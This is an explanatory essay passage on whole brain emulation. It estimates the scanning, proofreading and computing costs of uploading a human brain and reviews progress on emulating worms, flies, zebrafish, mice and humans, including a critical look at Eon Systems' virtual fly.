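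A commenter on Hanson's post fairly points out that Mandelbaum is objecting to an upload made from the wiring alone, which might be sluggish where the original was energetic. The objection is strong against that kind of upload but much weaker against the levels of emulation that the workshop favoured.

### The rules of long-term change

The most serious gap may be in knowledge of how brains change over time. Fast signalling, over milliseconds to seconds, looks tractable by contrast. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the neuron's electrical spike in 1952, and modern versions can be checked against recordings of real neurons. Researchers still disagree about how finely to divide each neuron, though two to five compartments seem to be enough for many purposes. Fast signalling also seems to tolerate some damage, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still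 think and speak.

Learning depends on plasticity, which takes minutes to days. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation without it to be "a severely confused mind", unable to form lasting memories.

Modellers do have rules for these changes. A common one depends on the order in which two neurons spike. Let Δt be the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's. The change in the synapse's strength w is then

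Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt is positive

Δw = −B × e^(Δt/τ) if Δt is negative

A and B set the size of the change, and τ, typically tens of milliseconds, sets how close together the spikes must be. The synapse strengthens if the sender fires first and weakens if it fires second. This rule captures a real effect, but it doesn't explain why the change also depends on how often the neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts.

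About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse, and lasting changes also require neurons to switch genes on and off. Much of this chemistry may be duplication that makes a few basic functions more reliable. If so, a few numbers per synapse could be enough to emulate it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that likely but left open whether a model would need the full chemistry.

The rules by which synapses change during learning are hard to work out because electron microscopy can image a piece of tissue only once, and no current method can follow the molecules in every synapse of a living brain for days while it learns. Researchers can study neurons in a dish for longer, but the neurons may behave differently than they would in an animal. The basic rules are probably much the same in everyone, though, so scientists might need to work them out only once, with adjustments for genetic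 differences.

Small errors in these rules could have large effects. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, leave people able to hold a conversation but impair their memory of it. They work by strengthening fast inhibitory signals, which shows that fast signalling and learning are hard to separate. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might wake up recognisably itself, then grow less like the original as it learned.

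An emulation with the wrong long-term rules could still be useful as a worker. A one-day copy of Alexander's surgeon would have little time to drift, though it would still have to remember the morning's patients in the afternoon. The long-term rules would have to be right for a copy to learn a new trade or for someone to live on as an upload for decades.

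## What would it take to scan and run a human brain?

Most participants at the 2007 workshop expected levels 4 to 6 to be detailed enough. If they are, we can at least estimate what scanning and running a whole human brain would require, because laboratories already scan brain tissue, trace its neurons and run simple models of them on a small scale.

### Imaging every synapse

To follow the thinnest axons and recognise synapses, microscopists need images made of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, an image of a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would contain 5 × 10^17 voxels. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so its image would contain about 1.2 × 10^21.

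The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones, which scan neighbouring patches of a slice at the same time. They capture up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but downtime and sample changes cut the average to between 100 and 200 million. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that at 200 million voxels a second, 20 machines would take about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 machine-years. When they extrapolate from a current project instead, they estimate that it would take 40 to 50 machines five years, or 200 to 250 machine-years.

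Even on the lower estimate, scanning a human brain would take 190,000 machine-years. Finishing within a decade would require 19,000 machines at $500,000 to $10 million each, or $10 billion to $190 billion in total. Maintenance would cost roughly as much again every three to five years. Only a handful of facilities own several such machines today.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. Such a microscope can't separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse for synapses at their normal size. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the tissue chemically and add water. The gel swells and pulls the proteins apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. After a sixteenfold expansion, 250 nanometres under the microscope corresponds to about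 16 nanometres in the original brain. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this method to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex, with a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth.

Electron microscopes produce only grey images, whereas expanded tissue can take up fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins. Tavakoli's team used these antibodies to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions, which electron microscopes usually miss. Another group stained more than 20 proteins in one sample, a few at a time. Protein labelling may be the method's main advantage for emulation, since modellers need to know what a synapse does as well as where it is.

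Imaging is still slow. Tavakoli's team took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre on a standard microscope. A newer design called ExA-SPIM captures voxels about 56 times as fast and costs only $175,000 to $250,000, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with Tavakoli's tissue preparation, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, costing $3 billion to $4 billion.

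| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels at 10 nanometres | 5 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Electron microscopy | 80 machine-years | 190,000 machine-years |
| Expansion microscopy, 2025 speed | 370 machine-years | 890,000 machine-years |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics (not yet demonstrated) | 7 machine-years | 16,000 machine-years |

The gel would also be hard to manage. A sixteenfold expansion increases volume about 4,000 times, so a human brain would become about five cubic metres of gel. Technicians might first cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each, then expand, stain and image every block while keeping track of how they fit together. Tissue can swell unevenly, and the results vary from batch to batch. Nobody has tried this at close to the scale of a human brain.

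X-ray imaging requires less slicing because X-rays pass through samples several millimetres thick. A collaboration called SYNAPSE has imaged tissue at a cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in a little over two years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, which is enough to locate cells but too coarse to show synapses.

At two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the brain's size, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. One forecast put the world's total digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Software can compress electron-microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the human images to about 20 exabytes. To collect the images in a year, the microscopes would have to send about 600 terabits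 a second before compression. Experiments at CERN's particle collider can produce raw data at more than ten times that rate, though they discard most of it immediately. The data would be expensive to handle, but they don't look like a fundamental obstacle.

### Tracing the neurons

If the slices are 20 nanometres thick, a millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images. Tracing software that lost the axon once in every 100,000 images would lose about four in ten axons of that length. Some human axons are much longer and run from the brain to the lower spine. The software may split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one, and people called proofreaders correct these mistakes.

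Proofreading has accounted for most of the cost of mapping brains. A single large neuron from mouse cortex can take 40 hours to proofread, even if only its local branches are checked. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues put the proofreading at more than $1 billion. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, a year's work for 150 million people.

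In 2025 Google researchers released PATHFINDER, a system that does much of this checking automatically. It generates many possible ways of joining the fragments. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons then judges which combinations have the branches, curves and proportions of a real neuron. On high-quality electron-microscope images, PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times as fast.

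Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours to proofread and cost $74 million at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders are paid. A human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. PATHFINDER makes a complete mouse map look affordable, but proofreading would have to become roughly a hundred times cheaper again before a human map did too.

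E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to give neurons the genes for 18 marker proteins. Each neuron makes its own combination of these proteins, which fills its branches and serves as a barcode. Antibodies make the barcode visible in expanded tissue. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18 possible barcodes, or about 262,000. Software can use the barcodes to recognise two pieces of the same neuron even when hundreds of micrometres between them are missing. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour.

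Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would by chance share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, though their positions would often distinguish them. Getting the viruses into nearly every neuron is harder, since one of the better ones that travel through the blood reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so a person would need the treatment before death to be uploaded this way, while PATHFINDER needs only good images of a preserved brain.

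### Recording a living brain

Modellers would also like to know what each neuron did while the brain was alive. To catch most spikes, they might sample every neuron 200 times a second, which means 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The largest recordings sample about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex twice a second. Recording the whole mouse brain would take 7,000 times as many measurements per second, and a human brain nearly 9 million times as many.

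These large recordings rely on calcium imaging. Researchers alter the neurons' genes so that the cells glow when calcium enters them during a spike, and watch them through a window in the skull. But brain tissue scatters light, and even the deepest-reaching version sees only 1 to 1.3 millimetres down, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. The microscope also scans point by point, so when it covers more neurons, it spends less time on each and the signal gets noisier. Brighter light would help, but it damages the cells. Because the glow outlasts the spike, closely spaced spikes also blur together.

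Electrodes can time a spike to within a millisecond, and they work deep in the brain. But they detect only nearby neurons, and enough of them to cover a whole brain would damage it unacceptably. During operations on patients, surgeons have used a single probe to record up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Ultrasound travels further through tissue than light, but so far it resolves nothing smaller than about 100 micrometres, which is too coarse for single neurons.

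Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future, and think human ones may never be possible. Scanning a preserved brain doesn't have the same limits, because microscopists can take years and divide the work among thousands of machines. An upload's parameters would therefore have to come mainly from structure, which is why the plan to learn the rules in small animals matters so much.

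Even a perfect recording might not be enough to set the parameters. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Experimenters can find out by switching one neuron on, usually with a light-sensitive protein, and watching the other. A fruit fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. Only about 0.01% of those pairs share a synapse, so a wiring map could reduce the list to about two million. This shortcut works only if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on one another, and the experiments on worms give some reason to doubt that. Nobody could run such tests throughout a living human brain.

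### How much arithmetic?

The computing power that a model needs is the product of three numbers:

operations per second = parts × operations per part in each step × steps per second

A finer level of detail usually increases all three. Sandberg and Bostrom made such estimates in 2008. The last column below compares their estimates with El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024 that reached 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second in a standard speed test.

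| Level of detail | Operations per second | Equivalent in El Capitans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (spiking neural network) | 10^18 | 0.6 |
| 5 (electrophysiology) | 10^22 | 5,700 |
| 6 (metabolome) | 10^25 | 5.7 million |

The entry for level 4 appears to be off by a factor of ten. The numbers printed beside it multiply to 10^19 if the model updates every connection separately. The difference matters little because moving up one level multiplies the demand by a thousand or more.

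Zanichelli and colleagues examine two models that are simple by the roadmap's standards. One treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and spikes when the total passes a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the ion channels in each, and includes synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Both leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia.

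For the five-compartment model, take 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 steps a second. Each step requires about 8 operations per synapse and 345 per neuron:

Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19

Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 345 × 10^4 ≈ 3 × 10^17

The synapses account for 98% of the computation, so simplifying the neurons reduces it very little. This may be why Schons gets a similar total, about 10^19, for a brain made of the simplest possible neurons. The total for five-compartment neurons is far below the roadmap's figure for level 5, mainly because five compartments is a very coarse way to divide a neuron.

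Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the largest AI computing clusters could run a human emulation of this kind. They cite Colossus, which had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in 2024 and a theoretical peak of about 10^20 operations a second. That comparison seems too generous, because an H100 reaches its top speed when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, as AI models do, but the calculations in a brain model are small and scattered. An H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second on such work, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 of them.

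### Why memory matters more

Moving the data is harder than calculating with it. If the current state of a synapse takes 16 bytes, reading every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so the emulation would need about nine million of them, and they would be idle most of the time while data loaded.

This imbalance, known as the memory wall, has been growing for decades. Every two years, the peak speed of processors has tripled, while the rate at which they can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for the links.

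But most of the reading is unnecessary, because many neurons fire only a few times a second and their synapses do little in between. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and calculates in one step how the synapse has changed since the previous spike. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each update takes 100 operations, the work on synapses falls from 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second to 1.7 × 10^16. In principle, fewer than 5,000 H100s could then do all the arithmetic for synapses and neurons. The reduction is smaller if neurons fire more often, and most simulation software for these processors does not yet support the method.

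The computer must still store every synapse, active or not. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Including long-term plasticity might double that, since the computer would also have to store a record of each synapse's recent activity, but storing some of the values less precisely could reduce the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this would take roughly 40,000 of them. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce the number to 10,000, though nobody has shown that a brain model would still behave correctly without them.

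A range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class processors therefore seems reasonable for one upload running at human speed, and Schons's figure of 20,000 falls within it. At $2 an hour to rent each processor, the upload would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Running costs would have to fall several hundredfold or more before the lawyer in Hanson's essay could compete with a human on $60 an hour. Chips with more memory will help, such as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which has 288 gigabytes but costs more than an H100.

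Communication between processors also limits an upload's speed. At human speed, the processors have 100 microseconds to complete each step. At the thousandfold speedup Hanson expects, they would have a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. They might not need to exchange messages at every step, because many signals in a real brain also take a millisecond or more to arrive. Even so, a computer spread across a large hall could probably run only a few times faster than a person, and Hanson's fast uploads would need a far more compact one. For now, even human speed is hard to reach. When researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, mostly because the processors were waiting for messages from one another.

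All these figures are for running a finished model. Engineers must first fit the model by adjusting its parameters until its behaviour matches the data, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable estimate of what this would require.

### A body and a world

Simulating the upload's body and surroundings should add little to the computing power needed. Vision supplies more data than any other sense, and the two optic nerves together contain about two million fibres. If each fibre carried 200 signals a second, the simulation would have to send 400 million signals a second to the emulated brain, whose synapses would be handling at least 170 trillion spikes a second. Physics software written for robotics already simulates joints, muscles and contact with objects on ordinary processors.

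A person's learned movements are tuned to the weight and length of their limbs, so an upload might need a fairly accurate copy of its old body to avoid relearning how to move. That would take careful measurement, but a body has only hundreds of muscles to simulate.

### From computing power to data

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed computing power and scanning facilities among the likely bottlenecks. The fastest supercomputer that year had only just reached 10^15 operations a second, less than a thousandth of El Capitan's speed. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues considered a shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware.

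Schons points out that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has, yet nobody has built a faithful model of the worm. A lack of raw computing power can't have been the reason. Even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters, each of which needs a value. At the upper figure, a model of a human brain would have nearly 10^15 parameters, almost a thousand times as many as the largest AI models of late 2025.

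The most useful data are recordings and a wiring map from the same animal, but these are very rare. Where they exist, the map usually lacks the molecular labels that would help explain the recordings. Much of what laboratories have collected is also hard to get, and experts who spoke to Zanichelli and colleagues guessed that less than 5% of it is public.

Emulating a human brain would still require scanning facilities. Schons estimates that a first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, and later ones tens of billions each, because the microscopes would already be paid for. A rich government could afford that, but present methods can't produce a complete recording of a living human brain at any price.

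## How far has the work come?

The shortage of data is least severe in small animals, where Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap begins. Its milestones are a partial emulation of one piece of a nervous system, then a worm, another invertebrate such as a snail or an insect, a small mammal, a large mammal, and finally a human. By December 2026 researchers had reached only the first. They had working models of several fruit fly circuits, built from the fly's wiring, but no faithful emulation of any whole animal, not even the worm.

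Zanichelli and colleagues review the five species that have received most of the attention. The amount of data falls steeply as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | 70% to 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Cells in the upper third of the brain |
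| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | About 100 |

### What a model must contain

Zanichelli and colleagues place brain models on seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation. They define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that meets a set of minimum requirements on these scales.

| Scale | Pure simulation | Full emulation |
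|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or invented | A complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body's |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Synapses change strength, grow and disappear |
| Neuron model | Simple units that don't spike | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several systems that interact, with feedback |
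| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or finer |

A model can score high on one measure and low on another, so the number of neurons alone is a poor measure of progress. Schons argues that any emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, plasticity, and some account of hormones and of cells other than neurons. No existing model has all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models from 0 to 3 on ten features. None did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

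### Why the worm still has no emulation

The worm map that White's team published in 1986 took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. The team combined slices from five worms, including a larva and a male, so the map doesn't match any single animal. Researchers now have about ten maps of individual worms. As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters for a model.

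None of these maps shows how a neuron responds to its inputs. Experimenters can measure that with an electrode, but they have to cut through the worm's outer layer, hold it still and work on one or a few cells at a time. Imaging covers more neurons. In 2023 Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms, in 16-minute sessions. But they took only 1.7 measurements a second, and no large set of recordings covers 90% of a worm's neurons. Schons blames the worm's movement. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

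The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act over seconds or hours. Biologists have identified 461 pairings between a peptide and a receptor that responds to it, but no simulation of the worm includes them.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, tried to simulate a worm from its ion channels up to its muscles. Measurements existed for only a few of the channels, so the modellers inferred the rest from similar channels in other species. Their simulated worm can crawl, but in the version they described in 2018, signals went only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the worm touched or smelled could affect what it did next.

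BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, closes that loop. Its 136 neurons drive a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movement changes what the neurons sense. Each neuron is divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel. The modellers compared five of the neurons with electrode recordings, and compared the pattern of correlations across the network with imaging of real worms. The simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical, as real worms do. It moved forward less well when the modellers removed the synapses or the gap junctions.

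This model is probably the closest to a worm emulation, but it is still far from one. It has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and one main behaviour. Most of its neurons use parameters from whichever of the five measured cells had a similar function. Its match with recorded activity is partly built in, because an optimisation program chose the synapses' properties to reproduce those recordings. The program was not strictly constrained by which transmitter each neuron uses.

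Simeon and colleagues (2024) left out the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would require roughly 30 times as much data, or some 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because the networks' internal parts don't correspond to anything in the worm.

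No one has emulated the worm yet, partly for organisational reasons. No single laboratory has all the skills needed, and the existing data come from many groups in different formats. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for years, said in 2021 that the field needed one institute to bring the specialists together. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's nervous system to work out how every neuron responds, which would probably take thousands of hours of experiments.

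The long wait since 1986 is weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because nobody has collected the data for a fair test. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that mapping the wiring is most of the work of building an emulation. If a project like Haspel's collected that data and the resulting model still failed, the case against emulation would be far stronger.

### The fruit fly

FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, covers one female's 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. In September 2026, a team from Google, the Janelia research campus and Cambridge published a combined map of a male's brain and nerve cord in the journal *Cell*. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the male map's size as 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections, though only 40.1% of those connections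 have a proofread neuron at both ends.

The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscience writer Mineault (2026) calls the cord's inclusion a potential game changer because modellers can now follow real wiring from the brain toward the muscles.

Recordings of brain activity lag behind the maps. Air-filled breathing tubes run through the fly's brain and scatter the light used for imaging. One team surgically removed tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but its microscope could not separate objects less than 10 micrometres apart in depth, and most of the fly's cell bodies are smaller than that.

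Shiu and colleagues built the best-known model of the whole fly brain from the FlyWire map in 2024. Its neurons are single points that leak charge, and all of them have the same threshold for spiking and the same rate of leakage. The only differences between them are in their connections. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w(i,j) = W × s(j) × n(i,j)

where n(i,j) is the number of synapses from j to i, and s(j) is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single number for the entire brain. A neuron with 20 synapses onto another therefore has four times the effect of one with five.

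The modellers took the signs from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter. They set W to match one known response, in which a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube should reach about 80% of its maximum firing rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second.

The researchers then tested the model on things they hadn't tuned it for. In simulation, they stimulated neurons that sense water or bitterness, and the touch sensors in the antennae that trigger grooming, and compared the results with real flies. In some experiments they imaged the neurons the model predicted would respond. In others they switched particular neurons off, or activated them with light, to see whether the fly's behaviour changed as predicted. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. One new finding was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

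Since the modellers adjusted only one number, this is good evidence that wiring determines much of what these circuits do. The model has about 127,400 neurons, just enough to pass the 90% threshold for a whole brain. But its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, while a real fly's brain is always active. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has simulated a fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting levels. Without this resting activity, the model can't show anything like sleep or wakefulness, so it falls short of the roadmap's level 3. It also leaves out gap junctions and plasticity, and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals.

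Another fly model covers about 45,000 neurons in the part of the visual system that detects motion. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took its wiring from scans and had a computer adjust the properties of each cell type until the network could estimate the direction and speed of movement in film clips. The model's neurons came to respond most strongly to the same directions of motion as the corresponding neurons in real flies, even though the training used only the film clips. This match appeared only when the model had the correct wiring and the correct sign (excitatory or inhibitory) for its synapses.

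These two models are the best evidence that researchers have reached the first milestone, at least at a coarse level of detail. They may be a poor guide to mammals. Mineault points out that one fly's brain is wired much like another's, and that learning shapes a mammal's cortex more than it shapes a fly's brain.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. Eon claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body, The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In the announcement, quoted by Futurism, Eon attributed "multiple distinct behaviors" to the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics.

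Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes an integration of existing parts. The brain is the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu now works for Eon. The visual system is Lappalainen's. The body is NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 independent joints that other researchers built from an X-ray scan of a fly.

The virtual fly's brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the fly touches sugar or dust collects on it, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the connectome to a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. The program measures their activity and passes the result to software controllers that move the body.

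The wiring therefore accounts for which commands follow from which sensations, such as how dust on the antennae activates the neurons that start grooming. The leg movements for walking come instead from controllers already trained to imitate real flies, which Eon's engineers changed only slightly. The engineers also decided by hand how sharply activity in a steering neuron should turn the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used a handful. The visual model sends activity into the brain, but Eon calls this "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on behaviour.

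Nexithon Technologies says the virtual fly is 91% accurate. That figure seems to come from the earlier model, which had no body and was scored on 164 predictions. Eon's account gives no accuracy figure for the embodied version.

Within weeks, critics had shown that a realistic walk proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to the body of a fly. They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. Then they trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching real flies. The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Only the added network had learned, so a randomly wired brain could have worked equally well.

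Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model that Eon used, makes a similar point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Turaga thinks any random network might have produced a walking fly in Eon's setup, and says the company hasn't published enough detail to tell. Shiu concedes that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

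The criticism seems decisive about the walking. It has less force against the grooming and feeding, because Eon triggers those through neurons whose roles biologists already knew, and experiments on real flies support the connections between them. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests trying the same thing with a randomly connected brain as a control. If that fly still stopped to groom whenever it got dusty, the real wiring would be irrelevant to the result.

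Eon's fly also can't learn. When a real male fly fails at courtship, the experience changes some of its synapses, and the fly remembers it. In the model, every connection strength w(i,j) is fixed. An event can briefly change the neurons' voltages, but they return to rest once the activity dies away, so the model responds to the hundredth drop of sugar just as it did to the first. For the model to learn, the modellers would have to add a rule by which activity changes w(i,j), and a wiring map doesn't contain one.

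When the male fly map came out in September, hobbyists connected it to video games such as Doom and Minecraft. Mineault examined the demonstrations that had public code, found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies." The creator of one demonstration, in which the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the fly had trained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

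### Larval zebrafish

A young zebrafish may soon be a better test than the fly, because its brain is transparent and microscopes can record activity in nearly all of it. The main dataset, ZAPBench, comes from one fish. Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) held its head still and recorded more than 70,000 neurons about once a second for two hours, while it watched moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. They also recorded the nerves to its tail, so that the scene could move in response when the fish tried to swim.

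The same team then imaged this fish's brain with an electron microscope. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the wiring map to be finished in about a year. Together, the two datasets would show what most of the neurons in one vertebrate's brain did and how they were connected.

So far, the models trained on ZAPBench use only the recordings of brain activity. They predict the next moments from the previous ones, and their predictions get less accurate further into the future. Adding data from two other fish didn't improve them. Their time resolution is also limited, since the fastest neurons in the fish fire about a hundred times for every picture the microscope takes. Another group has recorded electrical activity 200 times a second in a quarter to a third of the brain, though in only one fish.

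Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) used one fish's wiring to model about 3,000 brainstem neurons that help control the eyes. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. This suggests that one fish's wiring can be informative about the species. The model's equations are very simple and leave out spikes, so it is an emulation only in a loose sense.

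### Mice and rats

The largest dataset combining neural activity and wiring from a mammal covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in it over six days, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. Software found 523 million synapses among roughly 120,000 neurons, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain.

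Models of the mouse brain also cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute has one with 230,000 neurons of visual cortex, about 52,000 of them modelled in detail. Its builders tuned the connections to match recorded firing rates, and the model then responded to moving stripes much as a real mouse's cortex does. But a later study found that the model had the wrong pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex, even though its firing rates had been tuned to match recordings. To correct the pattern, the modellers had to change connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

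Wang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and trained a neural network on recordings from mice watching films. It predicts how tens of thousands of neurons will respond to films the mice have never seen, and its core can be reused for new mice with little retraining. The network doesn't use the brain's wiring, so it too is a simulation.

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that began in 2005, produced the most ambitious rodent model. It covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Because the team had no connectome, they placed digital copies of known neurons in the volume, joined them wherever their branches came close, and pruned the connections until the density of synapses matched real tissue. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living rat, and the model reproduced several laboratory experiments. The team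 released their software and part of the model, and later modellers have built on their methods.

The model is at best a generic rat cortex, not a copy of any particular rat's, and it contains nothing a rat had learned. Yves Frégnac, a critic of the model, describes the aim as a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense". How close neurons are may also be a poor guide to which ones connect. The modellers filled gaps with data from mice and from other areas of the cortex, and a match with recordings doesn't show that their settings were right.

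Blue Brain's founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The Human Brain Project, a European Union programme that he helped to launch in 2013, pursued that goal. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its aims and management in 2014, and under new leaders it moved away from simulating a whole brain. It ended in 2023 without having emulated a human brain or even a mouse brain, but it had produced detailed brain atlases, computers with brain-like designs, and EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and modelling.

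### Large mammals and humans

In large mammals other than humans, researchers have mapped little beyond small samples of monkey cortex. The largest mapped human sample is about a cubic millimetre of brain tissue that surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged it and identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but the first release included only 104 proofread cells.

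Because so little of the human brain's wiring has been mapped, human-scale models have mostly tested what computers can handle. A Japanese simulation of the cerebellum had 68 billion neurons and reproduced a reflex that steadies the eyes, running 578 times slower than real time. The Fudan University simulation covers the whole brain. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which took about ten hours.

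The model's wiring came from scans of one researcher's brain, mainly by magnetic resonance imaging. Each point in the scan was a cube three millimetres across, which holds about two million neurons on average. The researchers could estimate from the scan how strongly one cube connects to another, but not which neurons connect, so the program assigned individual connections by probability. To fit the model onto the machine, they gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

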